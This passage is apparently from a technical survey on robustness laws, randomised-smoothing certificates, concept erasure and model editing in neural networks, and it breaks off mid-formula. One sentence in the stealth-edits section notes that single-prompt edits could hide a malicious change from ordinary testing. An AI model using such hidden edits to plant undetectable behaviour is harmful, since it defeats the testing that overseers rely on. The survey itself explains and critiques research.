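The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies a condition Bubeck and Sellke call isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that for any function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant. This is concentration of measure stated for functions instead of sets. For normally distributed inputs with a typical length of 1, c is 1.

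Leaving out constants, the proof goes as follows.

1. No model can predict the noise in a label. If the training error is below σ², the outputs must have matched some of the noise by memorising it.
2. Consider one model chosen before anyone draws the data. By isoperimetry, its outputs mostly stay within L√(c/d) of their mean, so they have little variation with which to match the noise. The probability that they match it by luck is about exp(−nε²d/(cL²)).
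3. Nearly identical parameters give nearly identical outputs, so a family with p parameters behaves like roughly eᵖ separate models.
4. The probability that any of these models fits the noise is at most eᵖ times the probability in step 2. This is negligible unless p is at least about nε²d/(cL²), and solving for L gives the law.

The factor d comes entirely from step 2. Without isoperimetry, the outputs could vary over the whole range from −1 to 1, and the same argument would show only that fitting the noise takes about nε² parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition and proves a lower bound of about ε√(n/p) for any bounded data. That bound does not settle whether n parameters could be enough for a smooth fit. The paper also gives a bound that does not depend on p and grows like n^(1/d). For the 60,000 images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, n^(1/d) is 1.01.

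The law's condition on parameter size also matters. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, recounts that Bubeck and Sellke built three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations, Shmalo proved the law up to a logarithmic factor, however large the weights. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel. A smooth function can have only slight bends, so smoothness itself limits the weights that affect the function.

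### From a scaling law to a number of parameters

Multiplying n by the number of pixel values gives 47 million parameters for MNIST, 154 million for CIFAR-10 and 193 billion for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 224×224 pixels. These figures take d to be the ambient dimension. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, notes that the law also holds in spaces without coordinates, where d is only a number in the concentration condition. Only the ratio d/c affects the result. If a tenth of the variance of normally distributed data lies in a single direction, d/c cannot exceed 10, regardless of the number of pixels.

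The intrinsic dimension is therefore a more sensible choice for d. Salvatore and colleagues estimated it at about 20 for photographs of a single class in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With d = 20, the requirement falls to 1 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 26 million for ImageNet, which many ordinary networks exceed. This is only a rough guide, because photographs with a low estimated dimension may still not satisfy isoperimetry with a moderate c.

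The product nd also leaves out the factor ε². Suppose a dataset has two classes, labelled −1 and 1, and 1% of the labels are flipped at random. Then σ² is about 0.04, and ε is at most σ² even if the model fits every label. For a dataset of MNIST's size, nd is 47 million, and multiplying it by the largest possible ε² gives 74,000 parameters. If the labels contain no noise, or the model does not memorise it, the law sets no minimum number of parameters.

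Peter gives a version with explicit constants, in which the Lipschitz constant is at least

(ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is at least 3.9 times p. With p = n, and with ε and c both equal to 1, this exceeds 1 only if d is above a million. Yet a model that outputs 1 and −1 at two typical points, which are about 1.4 apart, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4 anyway. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true limit may be much stronger. But the proof establishes how the requirement grows with n and d, and does not give a usable parameter count for any of these datasets.

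Peter also weakens the assumptions. The rate stays the same for inputs that depend on one another in sequence and, if Q is at most 61n, for some distributions with weaker concentration. For a mixture of distributions with different values of c, the average c can replace the largest. Applying the law to real images still requires checking their concentration.

### The extension to classifiers

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. They consider a finite family of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of their number, which plays the role of the parameter count. If a classifier's training error is lower by ε than the best true error rate in the family, and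 p is at least n, its stability is at most about

(1/ε)·√(cp/(nd)).

High stability again requires p to be about nd, given mild conditions on the shape of the classes. Without those conditions, von Berg and colleagues prove only a bound proportional to p/(n√d), the rate Peter cites. At MNIST's size, the weaker bound would allow high stability starting from about 1.7 million parameters, compared with 47 million for the stronger one.

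Extra parameters cannot help much, though, if the data form a single isoperimetric distribution. When a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the inputs, concentration alone keeps its stability below about 4.2·√(c/d), however many parameters it has. The law is more informative for mixtures, such as data with a separate cluster for each class, and von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to these.

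They tested the trend on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks of different widths, each trained to at least 99% accuracy on its training data. They estimated stability by increasing the strength of an attack until the predicted label changed. Stability rose with width and then levelled off. The eight-layer networks for CIFAR-10 had roughly 1 to 36 million parameters, all below the 154 million that the ambient dimension suggests.

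These experiments support a link between size and stability, but they do not test the predicted product nd, because they varied only the networks on each dataset. A direct test would vary the number of examples, n, and the dimension of the data, d, then check whether the required size grew in proportion to both. In a smaller experiment on normally distributed data, von Berg and colleagues increased the variance, which weakens concentration. The plateau disappeared and the widest networks became less stable, though they consider this result preliminary.

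Even if the law were confirmed, it would give only a necessary condition for robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on networks in which the first layer stays random and only the last layer is trained. In their setting, these networks remained fragile no matter how many parameters they had, while another simplified type of network became robust at about nd parameters.

The law also concerns the fit to the training data and does not directly give robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. If a model fits its noisy training labels exactly, its average worst-case squared error under perturbations of size ρ is higher on new data than on the training data by at least σ² − L²ρ². A smooth model that has memorised noise can therefore look robust on its training data and do worse on new data, because it cannot predict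 the noise in new labels.

### Certifying a prediction by voting

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size can change a prediction. Randomised smoothing, the best-known way to certify large networks, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an existing classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

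Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee for normally distributed noise. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. If the leading class has a vote share of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

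With σ = 0.5, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, R is 1.16. The proof uses the worst case, a classifier whose leading class loses votes fastest as the image moves. A flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation separates its two classes, so each class occupies a half-space, the shape that grows least in the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions. After a perturbation of length s, the leading class keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ) of the votes. This share stays above one half until s reaches σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R with two classes. Since a half-space classifier changes its answer at that distance, nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

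The theorem holds for any underlying classifier, including a network of any size. But a program can only estimate the vote shares. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. With those settings, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

The certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate at least that large. For ImageNet, the 2019 results were:

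| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to recognise.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, eased this trade-off. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used one to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The theorem applies to any classifier, so the certificate covers the two models used together. Without retraining either model, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% in 2019.

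### Why the ℓ∞ radius shrinks

These figures all use ℓ2 distance. An attacker who can change each of d values by r can move the image by an ℓ2 distance of r√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances. Three papers from 2020 showed that no other kind of noise can do much better for ℓ∞.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each of an input's d values from a single continuous, symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of the values. The noise typically changes this sum by σ√d, because most of it cancels out. An attacker who adds r to every value changes the sum by rd, so an r of order σ/√d is enough to change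 the answer. For vote shares of 99% and 1%, the paper's upper bound on the ℓ∞ radius is 7.1σ/√d, about three times what normal noise achieves. Noise spread evenly over an interval gives a much smaller radius, below 2√3·σ/d.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed the noise in different pixels to be related. For a certificate to hold for every underlying classifier, the noise must hide every permitted perturbation, because otherwise some classifier could detect the perturbation and change its answer. They proved that for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance of the noise in at least 99% of the pixel values must grow in proportion to the input dimension d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer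 under noise.

The table applies this to two common image sizes, with σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 99% and 1%. One brightness level is 1/255 of the full range.

| | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| ℓ∞ radius certified with normal noise | 5.4 levels | 0.76 levels |
| Kumar and colleagues' limit for independent noise | 16.3 levels | 2.3 levels |
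| ℓ2 radius needed to certify 8 levels | 1.7 | 12.2 |

The larger image has 49 times as many values, so its certified ℓ∞ radius is one-seventh as large. Certifying a radius of eight levels would take a σ of at least 3.2, even if all 100,000 votes agreed. The noise in each value would then typically be three times the full range from black to white.

However, the comparison assumes the same noise level at both sizes, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 7×7 block turns a 224×224 image into a 32×32 one and reduces independent noise by a factor of seven. A defender could also shrink the image first and smooth the small version. Averaging cannot enlarge an ℓ∞ change, so the certificate of 5.4 levels would carry over to the large image, though fine detail would be lost. The barriers rule out a classifier that depends on that detail and still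 has a large ℓ∞ certificate from voting.

### Ways around the barriers

The 2020 theorems assume that a certificate uses only the vote shares under one kind of noise and must hold for every classifier with those shares. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* suggests collecting more information about the classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, describes double sampling, a method that also measures the vote under a second noise distribution, which can rule out the worst-case classifier. The method's developers proved that it can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, enough to keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as d increases. The radius cannot grow this fast for every classifier, because a half-space would still change its answer at Cohen and colleagues' radius.

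Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image of d values into two smaller ones with m and n values and smooth each separately. In their analysis, the upper limit on the certified ℓ2 radius falls like 1/√d for ordinary smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' formula for the radius does not contain d, but the vote shares in it can change with image size. For the split version, the limit falls like 1/√m + 1/√n, which is about 2.8/√d for two equal halves, so splitting improves the constant but not the rate of decline.

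The barriers still hold for the kind of certificate they describe. The gain from diffusion models came in ℓ2 distance, where the barriers do not force the certified radius to shrink at a fixed noise level. Double sampling avoids the barriers by using more information.

A missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network classified 71.0% of images correctly under standard attacks that changed each value by up to four brightness levels. For a 224×224 image, certifying that limit by ordinary smoothing would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. That is about twice the largest radius in the 2019 results, at which certified accuracy had fallen to 12%.

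## Limits on erasing a concept from a model

Concept erasure means removing information about a concept from a model's representations, or removing the model's ability to produce that concept. For example, a company might want to stop a hiring tool from using applicants' gender, or an image generator from drawing a particular person. Researchers have proved limits on both kinds of erasure. These limits come from statistical dependence between a concept and the rest of the data, or from overlap between related concepts, and none of the proofs uses concentration of measure.

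### Linear erasure

A simple classifier can often use a language model's representation of a short biography to tell whether the person is a man or a woman. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found the smallest change to the representations that hides such a concept from linear classifiers, which score each class with a weighted sum of the representation's numbers plus a constant. They count a concept as hidden if no linear classifier has a lower average loss than a constant guess that ignores the representation. This must hold for every convex loss function, including cross-entropy, a common loss for training classifiers.

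A concept is hidden from linear classifiers, meaning that none can beat a constant guess, exactly when all of its classes have the same mean representation. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss is never lower than it would be if the classifier saw only the mean of each class. If the means are the same, that input is identical for every class, so the classifier cannot beat a constant guess. If the means differ, a classifier trained with cross-entropy can use the difference to do better.

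Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the means equal:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all representations, and W is a transformation that makes the data vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁻¹ reverses W. The formula subtracts the part of x that correlates with the concept. No other linear transformation, with or without a shift, hides the concept with a smaller mean squared change to x.

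High dimension does not prevent a concept from being erased, because a concept with k classes correlates with at most k − 1 directions, however many dimensions the representation has. For a two-class concept, LEACE removes one direction. In BERT, a language model with 768 dimensions, that direction holds 0.13% of the total variance after the whitening matrix W equalises the variance across directions, and the share would be smaller in a model with more dimensions. Features that the model stores in superposition, along nearly perpendicular directions, lose little when it is removed.

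Earlier methods did much more damage than LEACE, which deleted 17 directions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT. For the same task, a method called iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 directions and still left some of the information behind.

When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, a classifier's accuracy at guessing the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But after the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the mean representations of all men and all women, while those of male nurses and female nurses can still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this global erasure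 from erasure within each task label.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even a linear score can carry information about group membership when the group means are equal. Suppose that everyone in one group has a score of 0, while two thirds of an equally large second group have −1 and the rest have 2. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE would change nothing. But a rule that assigns negative scores to the second group and all others to the first is right 83% of the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers convex losses, and the share of wrong answers is not one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also makes the point that a linear score can rank one group above the other more often than chance even when their means are equal.

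Non-linear classifiers can recover much more than linear ones. The two concentric spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied have the same mean, so LEACE would leave them unchanged, but a classifier that measures distance from the centre separates them perfectly.

The layers of a neural network are non-linear, so later layers may still be able to use a concept that has been erased at one layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at the input to every layer in turn. When they erased parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than predicting each word fragment from its overall frequency (2.66). The contrast with random directions suggests that the loss rose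 because language models depend heavily on grammar. Removing very few dimensions can therefore damage a model if those dimensions carry information it uses.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. They reason that a representation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form. They have not proved the conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to compute an eraser, not whether one exists.

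### Perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much information a representation can keep when a concept is perfectly erased from it. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the erased version. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X, and the mutual information I(Z;X) is the average number of bits that Z reveals about X. Erasure is perfect when I(Z;A) = 0, which means that no classifier of any kind can learn anything about A from Z. A constant Z would meet this condition but would be useless because it reveals nothing about X, so the aim is to find the largest possible I(Z;X).

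The answer follows from an identity:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X).

The first term on the right is zero under perfect erasure. The last term is zero because the eraser has access only to X, so Z contains no information about A beyond what X contains. The remaining term is at most H(X|A), the number of bits needed to specify X when the concept is already known.

This limit can be mild. Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 equally likely words, each with its own representation, and the concept divides them into two equal groups. Specifying a word takes 13.3 bits, and perfect erasure can keep up to 12.3 of them. The limit does not depend on the number of dimensions.

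The paper assumes that there are finitely many representations and that no two groups share one. Its main condition is that the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning that the groups have the same number of representations and the same set of probabilities. An eraser can then pair each representation in one group with an equally likely one in the other and give both the same output. The output does not reveal the group, but anyone who knows the group can recover the original representation exactly, as reaching the limit requires.

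If the distributions differ, the paper treats the limit as out of reach and looks for a randomised eraser that comes close. But the permutation condition is necessary only for erasers that always give the same output for the same input. Suppose that one group splits 50–50 between two representations and the other splits 90–10. An eraser can use three outputs with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% in both groups:

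| Original representation | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, 50% | always | – | – |
| First group, 50% | – | 4 times in 5 | 1 time in 5 |
| Second group, 90% | 5 times in 9 | 4 times in 9 | – |
| Second group, 10% | – | – | always |

This eraser reaches the limit exactly because its outputs are equally common in both groups and, within each group, every output comes from only one representation.

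An eraser can reach the limit without producing a useful result. Suppose half of the comments about each of two religions are toxic, and an eraser pairs every toxic comment about one religion with an equally likely harmless one about the other. This eraser can keep the maximum number of bits and still destroy all the information about toxicity.

The paper also tested its method by erasing religion from representations of online comments. These representations, which the paper calls GPT-4 representations, come from OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large and have 3,072 dimensions. The method leaked less about religion than existing methods and kept about as much of the original as other non-linear methods. A program that predicted toxicity from the erased representations treated the religious groups more equally, with little loss of accuracy.

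These results do not establish perfect erasure on real text, because the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples and measured leakage by training a classifier, and a stronger classifier might detect more. The eraser also applies a different rule to each group, so it must predict a new comment's religion label before erasing that information. Belrose and colleagues similarly suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it.

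### The overlap bound for image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models guided by a text prompt. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that thoroughly erasing one concept from such a model must disturb related concepts. They take a layer where the prompt influences the image and average its activations over all positions, so each prompt corresponds to one point. A concept's region is the set of points for all prompts whose images show that concept.

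They then expand every region by a distance ρ and define the entanglement coefficient κ as the share of the target's expanded region, by volume, that also belongs to other concepts' expanded regions. Suppose that after erasure no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε, and that activations for prompts about other concepts move by less than γ on average. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

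If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) therefore rules out leaving the other concepts' activations untouched (γ = 0).

The theorem has two stated assumptions. The first, smoothness, is that the probability that an image shows a given concept changes by at most a constant L times the distance the activation moves, even when editing the model causes the move. The second, minimum displacement, is that successful erasure moves the activation of every target prompt by at least some positive distance.

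1. Before erasure, a prompt in the target's region produces the target. Afterwards it does so with probability at most ε. By smoothness, its activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. A share κ of the target's expanded region also belongs to other concepts. The proof assumes that at least the same share of prompts about other concepts lands in this overlap.
3. The proof also assumes that the activations of those prompts move at least as far as the target's.
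4. The average displacement for other concepts is therefore at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

Like concentration of measure, the argument uses the expansion of sets, but it works the same way in two dimensions as in a thousand. If concentration had applied, expanding the region of any sizeable concept should have covered most of the others, but Wang and colleagues found no overlap between their targets and unrelated concepts such as jellyfish.

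### Weak points in the proof

Much of the conclusion depends on step 3, which Wang and colleagues justify by continuity. But a displacement can shrink continuously to zero between one prompt and another. Smoothness alone gives a weaker result. If a donkey prompt lies within ρ of a horse prompt, the original model must draw a horse for it with probability at least 1 − Lρ, and erasure must then move it by at least (1 − ε)/L − ρ. If donkey prompts never produce horses, smoothness implies that they lie at least 1/L from any horse prompt, and the bound no longer guarantees that they move. Assuming that they move anyway comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion.

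A method can erase a concept without moving that concept's own activations. For example, a filter that blocks finished pictures of horses would leave every activation unchanged. SEOT, one of the tested methods, came close to leaving activations unchanged. Wang and colleagues report that it caused no measurable displacement at the later layer where they compared methods, yet it removed castles from 98.0% of images and kept 98.2% of the neighbouring concepts.

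The assumption in step 2 conflicts with the paper's own figures. For horses, the researchers estimate κ at 0.81, with nearly all the overlap coming from seven neighbours, such as mares and donkeys. The theorem gives equal weight to each of the 64 other concepts in their vocabulary, so prompts about these seven neighbours make up only 11% of the total. The overlap therefore cannot contain 81% of prompts.

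Another problem is that the theorem's κ is a ratio of volumes, but the researchers estimated it by counting samples. They recorded activations for 50 prompts per concept and took the share of the target's activations that lay within ρ of an activation from any neighbouring concept. They describe this estimate, κ̂, as a lower bound on κ, but in high dimensions it can be far higher than κ. Suppose that the target and its neighbour each had one activation, half of ρ apart. The count would give an overlap of 100%. But the expanded regions would be two balls of radius ρ, and in 1,280 dimensions, the width of this layer, they would share only about one part in 10¹⁹ of their volume. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface, so a small shift puts most of it outside the other ball.

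Finally, the theorem predicts that activations move, which doesn't necessarily make images worse. Smoothness puts an upper limit on the harm a displacement can do, but no lower limit. In the experiments on erasing dogs, the methods ESD and STEREO moved the activations of neighbouring concepts by similar amounts on average (235 and 257), but ESD kept 93.5% of those concepts and STEREO kept 1.8%.

### Thirteen methods compared

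The proof is weak, but the trade-off could still exist. Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then used an image classifier to measure how often prompts naming the erased concept no longer produced it, and how well the model still drew neighbouring and unrelated concepts compared with the original.

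| Method | Target erased | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron (no castle) | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
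| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

(The separate results for STEREO's five targets average 98.5% erased, not 99.8%.)

No method both erased more than 90% of the target and kept more than 80% of the neighbours on average. Every method harmed neighbours more than unrelated concepts, so the damage does depend on similarity to the target. But CPE erased about as much as STEREO and kept four times as many neighbours, so thorough erasure does not require losses as heavy as STEREO's. In a stricter test with prompts that did not name the target, the target appeared in 0.5% of SLD's images and 3.5% of STEREO's, and SLD kept 58.8% of the neighbours.

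The main evidence that overlap determines the damage is that STEREO kept fewer neighbours as the estimated overlap rose:

| Target | κ̂ | Neighbours kept by STEREO | Neighbours that are kinds of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 0 of 6 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 1 of 5 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 4 of 7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 4 of 5 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 5 of 5 |

The last column, a rough count from the paper's lists, suggests a simpler explanation. The neighbours of "dog" were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, all of which are dogs. A model that can no longer draw any dog can't draw these either, and many users would call that a success. Erasing dogs while keeping labradors is logically impossible, however the network arranges its activations.

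Results were less extreme for five further targets, whose neighbours were nearly all kinds of the target. STEREO preserved 25.1% of these neighbours for snakes (κ̂ = 0.37) and 16.0% for cars (κ̂ = 0.83). Across all ten targets, methods passed both 90% erasure and 80% preservation only for castles and snakes, the two with the least estimated overlap. This fits the idea that overlap makes erasure harder, although the researchers tested only four methods on the second five targets.

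Wang and colleagues also checked the formula directly by calculating the value of L that would make the bound exact for STEREO. They found almost the same value for all five original targets, with a spread of 8%. However, they took κ̂ from one layer and the displacements from another. When both come from the same layer, the values no longer agree, and L ranges from 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles.

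The overlap estimates depend on the model and the denoising step. For castles, κ̂ was 0.77 at step 10 of 50 and 0.27 at step 25. In FLUX, a newer generator, the estimate was close to 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots, so it could not distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. Erasing dogs, cats or castles from FLUX with ESD left only 36–41% of the neighbours but over 95% of the unrelated concepts. Selective damage therefore occurs in more than one model, but the overlap formula remains untested in FLUX.

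### Incomplete erasure in practice

Another benchmark, in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), applies the opposite standard to members of a category. It counts the erasure of vehicles as a failure if the model can still draw a car. By that standard, keeping labradors after erasing dogs would also be a failure. Whether a trade-off exists can therefore depend on what the person requesting the erasure wants to keep.

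Saha and colleagues tested six methods on 5,056 prompts that combine everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials. Before erasure, the model drew the requested object in about 92% of images. Afterwards, it still drew the target in 23–34% of images, and it drew the concepts it was meant to keep in only 53–67%. Accuracy fell most for concepts similar to the target. UCE did better than ESD and another method, SPM, on both measures, so ESD and SPM had room to improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

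A model can also retain a concept despite low scores on ordinary prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that destroy its ability to produce the concept. It found that some methods that looked thorough in one kind of test failed in another, and that the more thorough methods tended to do more harm to unrelated concepts. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that erasure that works against ordinary text prompts largely fails with other kinds of input. The erasure rates in the comparison of thirteen methods are therefore best read as upper bounds, like robust accuracy measured with a fixed set of attacks.

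## Limits on editing one fact or behaviour

Model editing means changing a trained model's weights so that one fact or behaviour changes and everything else stays the same. For instance, a developer might want to update a language model with the name of a country's new prime minister without retraining it. Some researchers have used high-dimensional geometry to predict that this is easy, because in high dimensions a single input is far from all others and an edit can target it alone. Others have used it to predict that this is impossible, because the directions in which a model stores its facts are never exactly perpendicular, so an edit to one must disturb the rest.

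### Separating one point from all the others

The optimistic prediction rests on the stochastic separation theorems, which underlie Gorban and Tyukin's proposal for correcting single errors without retraining. If n + 1 points in n dimensions are in general position, a flat cut can divide them into any two groups. Larger sets have no such guarantee, but if the points are random, a flat cut can almost certainly separate any single point from all the rest, even when the number of points grows exponentially with n.

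This is easy to check on a sphere. For each point on the surface, we can cut the sphere halfway between the centre and the point, perpendicular to the line joining them. On an ordinary sphere, a quarter of the surface lies beyond the cut. In n dimensions the share is at most exp(−n/8), or about 1.4 parts in 100 billion when n = 200. 10,000 random points form about 50 million pairs, so in 200 dimensions the chance that any point lies beyond another's cut is below 0.1%.

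Real data vary more in some directions than in others, so Gorban and Tyukin use Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical formula that accounts for this. An engineer who has found an input that the system gets wrong can use the formula to calculate, in one step, a boundary between that input and the others, and then apply a correction only on that input's side.

### Edits that respond to a single prompt

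*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Gorban and Tyukin, applied this idea to language models. At each layer, many of these models rescale their representation of a prompt so that it lies on a sphere. The method uses one neuron as a detector, which responds only if a prompt's representation points in almost the same direction as that of the prompt to be corrected. The neuron's response then produces the new answer. In the experiments, the angle between the two directions had to be below about 5.7° (a cosine above 0.995).

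How often other prompts set off the detector depends on how spread out prompts are inside the model. Sutton and colleagues measure this with an intrinsic dimension based on pairs of prompts. If x and y are the representations of two random prompts, then

n(δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and δ sets how close the two must be to count as inseparable. Each additional dimension halves the probability of drawing an inseparable pair. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, n(0) is exactly d.

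Their theorem states that a random prompt sets off the detector with probability at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2),

where n is measured at a δ that matches the detector's threshold. If two prompts both set off the same detector, they must be close to each other, and a random pair is that close with probability 2^(−(1 + n)). The chance that two independent prompts both set it off is the square of the chance for one, which explains the factor of one half in the exponent. An intrinsic dimension of 39 is enough to limit false alarms to one in a million.

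Sutton and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension n from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. It was typically far below the number of coordinates and highest about halfway through the network. Because 20,000 prompts form only 200 million pairs, the estimate cannot support a guarantee much stronger than one false alarm in 14,000 prompts. In direct tests, they made 1,000 separate edits from each of two datasets, and in the middle and later layers almost no other prompt in the dataset set off a detector. False alarms remained extremely rare when they added 1,000 or 4,000 edits at once in an extra block. The early layers did worse, as expected from their lower intrinsic dimension.

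These edits are meant to change the answer to only one prompt, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a malicious edit.

### Edits that affect every input

The most common editing methods have no detector. They build on ROME, a method from 2022 that treats one of a model's weight matrices, W, as a memory. A list of numbers k that represents the subject of a fact (the key) goes in, and a list v = Wk that represents what the model knows about it (the value) comes out. To replace v with v′, ROME changes the weights to

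W + (v′ − v)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C records how the existing keys vary.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what this does to every other fact. The value for another key j moves by p·(v′ − v), where

p = kᵀC⁻¹j / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

For the edited key itself, p is 1. For another fact to stay exactly as it was, p must be 0.

Apart from centring the data, Fisher's discriminant uses the same direction, C⁻¹k, to separate k from the other keys. The optimistic and pessimistic arguments therefore rely on nearly the same score. A detector ignores every score below its threshold, so it only needs p to be clearly less than 1. ROME has no threshold and changes the output for every key in proportion to its score. Random directions in high dimensions work well for a detector because their scores are close to zero, but ROME still changes the outputs slightly because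 the scores are rarely exactly zero.

If the keys are random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is 1/64, so one edit moves the value of an unrelated fact by about 1.6% of the intended change. The effects of independent edits partly cancel out, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 1,000 edits it is √1,000/64, or about half of one intended change. If the effects all pointed the same way, the total would be almost 16 times the intended change. Whether a model still works after many edits therefore depends on how closely real keys and edits resemble random ones.

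### The locality-generalisation theorem

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that perfect locality and perfect generalisation cannot be combined. Locality means that other facts stay the same. Suppose that a layer with d dimensions stores n features in superposition, and let α = n/d be greater than 1. If an edit changes one feature's value from v to v′ exactly, the theorem states that the values of the other features move on average by at least

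(c/√d)·(1 − 1/α)·‖v′ − v‖,

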